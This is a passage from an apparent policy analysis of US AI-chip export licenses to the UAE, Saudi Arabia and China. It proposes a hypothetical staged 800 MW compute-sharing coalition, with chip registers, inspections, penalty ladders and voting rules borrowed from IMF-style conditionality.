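BIS still controls the list. It can remove companies as quickly as it added them, because export control rules are exempt from the usual public notice and comment period. New applicants need a decision from the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, still needs licenses, though BIS has said it intends to review its applications favorably.

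The permission for G42 and Core42, which expires automatically on 6 April 2027, is the part that most resembles an IMF instalment. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again. This default favors the provider because BIS doesn't have to do anything to stop the shipments.

The rule has problems as a condition. It doesn't define what makes a company American. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, but a minority sale might change very little about who runs the company. A real change of control would give US courts and regulators more power over G42, which could be worth more than the licenses were, but it wouldn't stop the UAE government from seizing the data centers.

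The lack of a limit on quantity also weakens the deadline. G42's reported share is 100,000 chips a year. At a steady rate, it would receive about 74,000 between July and the deadline, and would risk losing the remaining 26,000 of that year's supply. Without a cap, it could try to order all 100,000 before April and lose nothing that year if its permission lapsed. Shortages of chips, electricity and finished buildings may prevent this, but BIS doesn't control those shortages.

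The United States could also take back the UAE's trusted status. That would be a heavy penalty because the same rule also eased the UAE's imports of military equipment, satellites and parts for its drone program. It would also hurt the United States, which relies on the UAE as a military partner. By Schelling's reasoning about small threats, a threat to pause one company's chip licenses is easier to believe than a threat to break with an ally, but BIS has made such a pause harder to arrange.

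The UAE also has leverage, because it can withhold the investment it pledged to the United States. In October the two sides took turns, much as Schelling suggested, with investment plans followed by licenses. In July the UAE only "reaffirmed" its commitment to invest, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If the money comes slowly, the United States no longer has another batch of licenses to withhold from the companies on its list.

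### Commerce's reasons and the critics' reply

Most of the reasons Commerce gave had little to do with chips. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It also mentioned that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE's commitment to preventing diversion was one reason among several.

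These may be good reasons to reward an ally, but other countries learn from them, as they did from Pakistan's access to IMF money, that helping in a war counts for more than passing inspections.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, wrote that it was unclear what the United States received in return. Lawfare's earlier *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that the United States should make continued access to advanced chips depend on Gulf commitments, because only the United States could supply such chips at scale. On that view, Commerce gave up its leverage while that leverage was still strong.

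Critics also objected to how Commerce made the decision. MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The payment doesn't prove that MGX bought favorable treatment, but Commerce can't easily rule that out without a published review.

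*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports another fear, that G42 will rent its computing power to China. This was a fair concern in July. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi needed a license to buy the chips, as BIS had confirmed in guidance described in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). But renting computing power for ordinary commercial work seemed to fall outside the existing policy on training AI models for Chinese companies, which by Covington's account depended on knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons use.

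The November 2026 rule on remote access closed much of that gap. It also shows that the United States can still add conditions after it has given up licenses, as long as data centers want the next generation of chips. It is unclear whether the United States would enforce the rule against G42.

The best defense of the July rule may be that licensing had been slow. The UAE waited a year between the agreement and the first reported deliveries. A delayed benefit is worth less to the recipient, and a government that can't predict when its chips will come has more reason to talk to Huawei. But Commerce could have addressed this by issuing licenses faster or publishing a schedule, without removing the limit on quantity.

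### Saudi Arabia and China

Humain, a Saudi AI company, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, with the same limit and general conditions. Eight months later, G42 could import chips without a license but Humain couldn't. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE was the first Arab country to get trusted status.

Saudi Arabia's deal is closer to a staged arrangement, because Humain has to ask for more chips once it reaches 35,000. But Commerce hasn't published what Humain would have to do to catch up with G42. Humain may have fallen behind on security, or its government may have been less useful in the war. With a published standard, Humain would know which of these to work on.

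China's case is different because the United States treats the buyer as a rival. Under the Framework, BIS would have refused advanced chip sales to China by default. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved some chips to case-by-case review.

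Once the seller has paid the US government a share of the revenue, the buyer owes nothing further. The revenue share also gives the government a reason to keep approving sales, because at 25 percent, refusing a $1 billion order costs it $250 million.

Case-by-case licenses let BIS block each sale before it happens, which it can't now do with G42. But BIS has difficulty finding out what happened to the chips from the last sale. The same chip can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation, and an inspector who sees it in its rack can't tell which. The owner can also rent it to somebody else. American officials would need China's cooperation to inspect the chips at all, and China has little reason to give it.

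| Arrangement | Limit on quantity | What happens if the provider does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| IMF loan | One instalment at a time | Payments stop |
| Approved companies under the 2025 Framework | Rose each quarter until 2027 | The next increase goes ahead |
| G42 since July 2026 | None | Shipments continue until 6 April 2027, then need a new approval |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300s | Shipments stop at the limit |
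| Chinese buyers | Set by each license | No shipments |

BIS can refuse the next shipment to Chinese buyers, but it has little evidence on which to base that decision. In the UAE, it has an officer on the ground and a cooperative government, so it could collect good evidence, but it no longer makes regular decisions in which it could use that evidence.

### From one supplier to a coalition

These deals do show that chips are valuable enough that recipients will make real concessions to get them. The UAE agreed to invest in American data centers, and G42 accepted restrictions on its Chinese ties and, more recently, a deadline for changing its nationality. The Framework also shows that lawyers can write a rising schedule in precise units, with reporting duties. A coalition could borrow much of that text.

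The chip deals are weaker evidence about enforcement. The public record of the Gulf deals contains no case in which the United States found a breach, suspended shipments and later resumed them, whereas the IMF has hundreds of interrupted programs to learn from. Nobody yet knows how a government that has received 35,000 chips would respond if the next 35,000 were withheld for a reason it considered unfair.

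A single supplier can also change its plans more easily than a group can. One US administration wrote the Framework and the next one dropped it. A coalition that needed every member's agreement to change its schedule would be slower to abandon it, so its promises to deliver would be more believable. The same requirement could also make it slower to suspend anyone, unless suspension were automatic.

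Two-country deals also do not have to be consistent with each other. The United States can give the UAE better terms than Saudi Arabia and cite a war as the reason. If a coalition did this, every other member would ask for the UAE's terms, and those that had accepted inspections would question why they had needed to. The coalition would probably have to justify each exception in public, as the IMF does with its waivers, which might lead it to grant fewer.

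The purpose is different too. The United States was selling chips to earn revenue, gain military help and reduce China's role, and it could achieve those aims without ever learning how G42 used the chips. A coalition that shares compute to get its members to test dangerous systems would get nothing in return if it couldn't check the testing.

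## Designing a staged compute agreement

Researchers have proposed several coalitions that would share AI with countries that accept common rules, and the United States already leads a looser group with some of the same aims. None appears to release benefits in stages after a country joins. The 800-megawatt agreement below is a hypothetical example that no government or research group has proposed. It combines the Fund's methods with published cost estimates and inspection rules.

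### What others have proposed

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide what countries could share into resources for building AI (such as compute), access to finished systems, and profits. They note that leading states could offer these benefits only to countries that adopt common safety rules. In Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarizes, coalition members regulate AI at home and try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Shared benefits compensate countries for the burden of regulation.

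Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a plan in which a group of founding countries would invest in a single project and ban the most advanced training runs outside it. Non-members "in good standing" would receive equity and other benefits, while other countries would lose all AI-related trade. A country could presumably lose its good standing later, so the condition is ongoing, but the plan doesn't include a schedule.

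*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, would offer members access to the coalition's computing clusters. The team is part of a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would come into force in phases, but each phase adds duties rather than benefits. The draft is still useful here because it has detailed inspection rules.

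*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together as "a loose network of partners". One option it raises is an export framework, negotiated with allies, that favors coalition members and gives them a stake in shared standards such as data center security. As sketched, the framework rewards countries for membership and does not include a review before each delivery.

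The closest existing group is Pax Silica, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. By mid-2026 it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and Bean found few tangible results. In November ten partners, including India and the United States, signed another declaration on securing supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

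Pax Silica's members may already have faced a new condition after joining. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft US letter warning 35 signatories of the group's statements that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. But without a schedule of promised benefits, a country that ignored such a letter would know little about what it could lose.

### The terms of an 800 MW agreement

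Suppose a coalition lets a new member buy chips for 800 megawatts (MW) of data centers, in eight stages of 100 MW, six months apart. The first stage comes at admission and the last three and a half years later. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips account for a little over 200 MW, so each stage is roughly 50,000 chips. The member pays for the chips and the buildings, and the coalition gives it permission to buy and a reliable delivery date.

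| Type of condition | What the member has to do |
|---|---|
| Prior actions, before the first stage | Pass a law against re-exporting chips without permission. Declare every site with computing power above that of 16 H100s. Let inspectors compare its first inventory with sellers' shipping records. |
| Hard criteria, which stop the next stage if missed | Account for at least 99.9 percent of its chips on the test date. Move no chips without approval. Keep no undeclared sites. Test powerful AI models in the agreed way before release. |
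| Benchmarks, which the review weighs | Staff an export enforcement office. Inspect an agreed number of chip resellers. Set up a system for reporting AI accidents. |
| Data duties | Update the chip register every 90 days. Send usage records every month. Keep broken chips on the register until inspectors confirm their destruction. |

The 16-chip threshold, the 90-day register and the rule on broken chips come from MIRI's draft treaty, which also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so almost all individuals fall below the threshold.

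The chip count needs some tolerance. Otherwise one lost chip would put the member in breach, much as a tiny missed payment put Sri Lanka in breach. After four stages the member has about 200,000 chips, so the 99.9 percent rule allows 200 to be missing. A 99 percent rule would allow 2,000, nearly as many as the 2,400 in the Malaysian smuggling case.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating compute as a likely requirement for many other checks, such as monitoring what developers are training. The register would list each chip's site and serial number, and inspectors would compare it with sellers' records to find any chips the member had left out.

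Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the 200,000 were missing and inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 percent were missing, they would need to pick about 3,000 for the same chance. A single missing chip wouldn't prove a breach, but it would justify a full count. The method works only if inspectors choose the serial numbers themselves and the member can't bring in chips from elsewhere before the inspection.

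Inspectors could compare usage records with the electricity bill. If the records show half of a site's chips idle but the site draws nearly full power, the records may be wrong. Confirming that the member tested its models properly is harder. Inspectors could repeat some of the tests, but they would have to trust the member to tell them about every model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could help verify compliance without exposing private data, and could optionally enforce the rules automatically.

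Small undeclared sites would be the hardest to find, especially if they used chips that the coalition hadn't sold. Intelligence agencies probably know about most large data centers already. For the rest, MIRI's draft relies partly on whistleblowers, offering them protection and asylum, and on challenge inspections, which members can request when they suspect a violation. The team wants these inspections to happen within 24 hours.

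### The review calendar

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June | The member records where every chip is |
| 31 July | The member's deadline for the register and usage records |
| August | Inspectors visit sites of their choice |
| 10 September | Inspectors publish their findings, and the member has ten days to reply |
| 1 October | The next stage goes ahead or stops |

The next cycle would run from 31 December to 1 April. The data deadline allows a month less than the Fund's because a chip register should be easier to compile than a country's public accounts.

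### What a delay would cost the member

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in the United States. They estimate it would be worth about $10 billion over its life, after costs, and would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A six-month delay would cost about $353 million.

After four stages, the member takes in about $800 million a month. If the coalition delays the fifth stage by six months, the member loses less than its four existing sites earn in two weeks.

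| Stages delivered | Monthly revenue | Cost of delaying only the next stage by six months | Cost of delaying all remaining stages by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 54 days' revenue | About a year's revenue |
| 4 | $800 million | 13 days' revenue | 54 days' revenue |
| 7 | $1.4 billion | 8 days' revenue | 8 days' revenue |

However, if the member kept a quarter of its revenue after paying for chips, buildings, power and taxes, its profit would be $200 million a month, and the delay would cost it nearly eight weeks' profit. The revenue figures are also high, because a new site takes about a year to reach full capacity and monthly revenue per site could fall into the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips.

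The $353 million is probably too low for a member that has already finished and paid for its building, because the model assumes that a delay also postpones much of the spending. Even so, a determined government could probably absorb the penalty of a six-month delay late in the schedule. The penalty may affect the government even less if a private company owns the sites.

Permanently denying the fifth stage would cost the member up to $10 billion, about 28 times as much as the delay. The member would lose the full amount only if it could never fill the building with other chips. If it found equivalent chips after 18 months, it would lose about $877 million.

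A coalition may be unwilling to impose a $10 billion penalty, but it could cancel a small part of a stage. Most data center costs rise in proportion to size, so 10 MW is worth about $1 billion. Permanently cutting the member's allowance by 10 MW would cost it nearly three times as much as delaying a whole 100 MW stage by six months. The ladder of responses could include both penalties.

| What happened | Response | Rough cost to the member after stage four |
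|---|---|---|
| The member sends its data late | The next stage waits for the data | $60 million a month |
| The member misses a benchmark | The coalition asks for an explanation and can make the step a prior action | Nothing at first |
| The member reports too many missing chips | Cancel 5 MW | $500 million |
| Inspectors find missing chips that the member hid | Cancel 20 MW | $2 billion |
| The member refuses an inspection | Push back all remaining stages until it agrees | $1.4 billion for six months |
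| The member secretly supplies a banned buyer on a large scale | End deliveries | Up to $40 billion |

A member that reports missing chips loses $500 million, but it loses $2 billion if it stays silent and inspectors find out. It therefore has a financial reason to report its own breaches if it thinks inspectors have more than a one in four chance of finding them.

### If the coalition can also switch chips off

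The threat is much larger if the delivered chips need operating licenses. A suspension after stage four could then shut down 400 MW of running chips once their current licenses expire. The member would lose $800 million a month, or $4.8 billion over six months, nearly 14 times the cost of delaying the fifth stage.

Most of that lost revenue would also be lost cash, because the member has already paid for the chips and saves little besides electricity, which is a small expense for these sites. In Carnegie's model, doubling the price of electricity costs a site $441 million over its life.

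This threat also grows with each delivery. After the eighth stage the coalition has nothing left to deliver, but it could still stop $1.6 billion a month in revenue. That would largely solve the last-instalment problem, as long as the lock holds.

The larger threat might also keep countries from joining. As a compromise, the coalition could require licenses for only one site in four. After stage four, the coalition could then switch off 100 MW. This would cost the member $200 million a month, so in under two months the loss would exceed the cost of a six-month delay. The member could keep hospitals and other essential users on the sites that don't need licenses.

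### Who decides

Suppose the coalition has nine members, and the eight that are not under review vote on whether to suspend the ninth.

| Voting rule | Friendly votes the member needs to keep its shipments |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree to suspend | 1 |
| Two thirds must agree to suspend | 3 |
| A majority must agree to suspend | 4 |
| Suspension is automatic unless two thirds vote to continue | 6 |

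MIRI's draft requires its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to decide by consensus. Neither country would be likely to join a body that could outvote it, but the rule also lets either one protect an ally by withholding consent. Forethought's plan weights votes by ownership, which would give the biggest investors the most control.

Automatic suspension makes sense for the hard criteria in the 800 MW agreement, because inspectors can establish whether chips are missing. Two thirds of the other members could still vote to continue shipments, but they would have to publish their reasons. Benchmarks involve more judgment, so a majority would have to vote to withhold a stage over a missed benchmark.

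Sometimes inspectors will suspect a breach before they can prove it. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can make certain urgent rule changes immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. A compute coalition could similarly let its chief inspector pause a shipment for 30 days.

Automatic suspension makes it harder for a member's allies to protect it, but they may put pressure on the inspectors instead. No voting rule works if the country that controls the chips ignores the result, for example by refusing an export license after the coalition has approved a stage. The United States would have to write the coalition's decisions into its export rules, and a later administration could still change those rules.

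### Suppliers and the fear of being squeezed

The coalition could give chipmakers less reason to lobby against a suspension by offering the withheld chips to another member. As long as demand exceeds supply, the chipmakers lose little. But the member next in line would then gain from the suspension, so it shouldn't vote on it.

The member worries that once it has spent money on buildings, the coalition will make new demands. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that most countries in their study need two to three years to get from project approval to a first working site, and the chips usually arrive near the end. If a new stage starts every six months, even a member that builds each site in two years would have about four under way at once. The coalition could then threaten to withhold chips from those sites unless the member supported it on an unrelated issue, such as a trade dispute.

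In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The order concerned models rather than chips, but it showed how suddenly foreign users could lose access to American AI. Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can create dependencies that leading states may exploit, and that some of those states may see this as an advantage.

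Several safeguards could make squeezing harder:

- New conditions apply only to sites that the member hasn't started building, unless the same conditions also bind the countries that supply the chips.
- If the coalition misses its own review deadline, the stage goes ahead. If the member's data are late, the stage waits.
- If the coalition withholds a stage and an independent panel finds no breach, it compensates the member. Carnegie's estimate suggests about $60 million for each month of delay to one site.

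The first safeguard has a drawback. If the coalition learned of a new danger from AI while several sites were under construction, it could respond quickly only with rules that its chip suppliers were willing to follow themselves.

The agreement should also specify what happens when a member leaves. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state has 12 months to help put its large chip clusters out of use. This gives the coalition strong leverage, but a government that had paid for 400,000 chips would probably refuse to sign an agreement with that term. It might accept losing its right to replacement chips instead. That loss would still matter, because Carnegie's model assumes that owners replace their chips every four years.

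### Strict entry tests instead of later conditions

A coalition could avoid most of this by admitting members selectively and giving them everything at once. The Fund has offered something similar since 2009 through its Flexible Credit Line, which is for countries with very strong policies and a good record. Once the Board approves a line, the country can draw the full amount whenever it wants, with no targets to meet. For a two-year line, the Fund checks once, after the first year, that the country still qualifies.

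Under this approach, the country knows that the money will be there in a crisis, and the Fund doesn't have to negotiate dozens of conditions with a government that would probably run sensible policies anyway. But only a handful of countries, including Mexico, Poland and Colombia, have had such a credit line.

A compute coalition could copy the entry test, but it would lack two of the Fund's protections. The Fund's credit lines expire, so a country must qualify again to get another, and any money it draws must be repaid. If the coalition delivered all 800 MW at admission and a new government stopped testing AI models the following year, the coalition would have nothing left to withhold. The UAE's route to license-free chips moved partly in this direction, although the United States kept the power to remove companies from its list.

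Entry tests could still be useful for countries with a long record of controlling sensitive exports. The coalition could give them larger stages or review them only once a year. It should still require them to keep a chip register, because a good record doesn't help anyone find chips that disappear later. New members could earn the same treatment after, say, four clean reviews.

### Would countries build their own supply instead?

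Some countries dislike the Fund's conditions enough to build up large reserves so that they won't need its loans. South Korea borrowed from the Fund in 1997 and ended that year with about $20 billion in reserves. Ten years later it had about $262 billion. When it ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve rather than the Fund.

This fits the idea that Fund loans carry a stigma, but countries also build reserves for other reasons. Joshua Aizenman and Jaewoo Lee found in 2007 that wanting to guard against financial crises explained reserve growth better than wanting to keep exports cheap. But a government may fear the crisis more than the Fund's conditions, and reserves protect it from both. China built up the largest reserves of all, though it hadn't needed a Fund program in the Asian crisis. So Fund conditions probably encouraged some countries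 to save more, but it's hard to say how much.

Something similar seems to be happening with compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposes that countries it calls "bridge powers" pool their infrastructure and research, partly to preserve their sovereignty. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reported that even close US allies were calling for compute from outside the United States. France and the UAE are pursuing a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion.

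But building an independent supply of compute is much harder than saving dollars. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and Carnegie found that construction of the EU's planned "Gigafactories" had not begun more than a year after they were announced. A new data center also needs chips, most of which American companies design. A Taiwanese company makes nearly all of those, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to print the most advanced designs. If these countries belong to the coalition, an outsider's main options are to stockpile chips or buy from China.

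The coalition's advantage would shrink if some of those suppliers joined a rival group. It also depends on how much countries trust the coalition to keep its commitments. Suppose a country could get equally good chips from an independent supply, but a year later. In Carnegie's model, that delay would cost $543 million for a $10 billion site, or a little over 5 percent of its value. If the country saw more than about a 5 percent chance that the coalition would unfairly and permanently deny it the chips, it would do better to wait for the independent supply.
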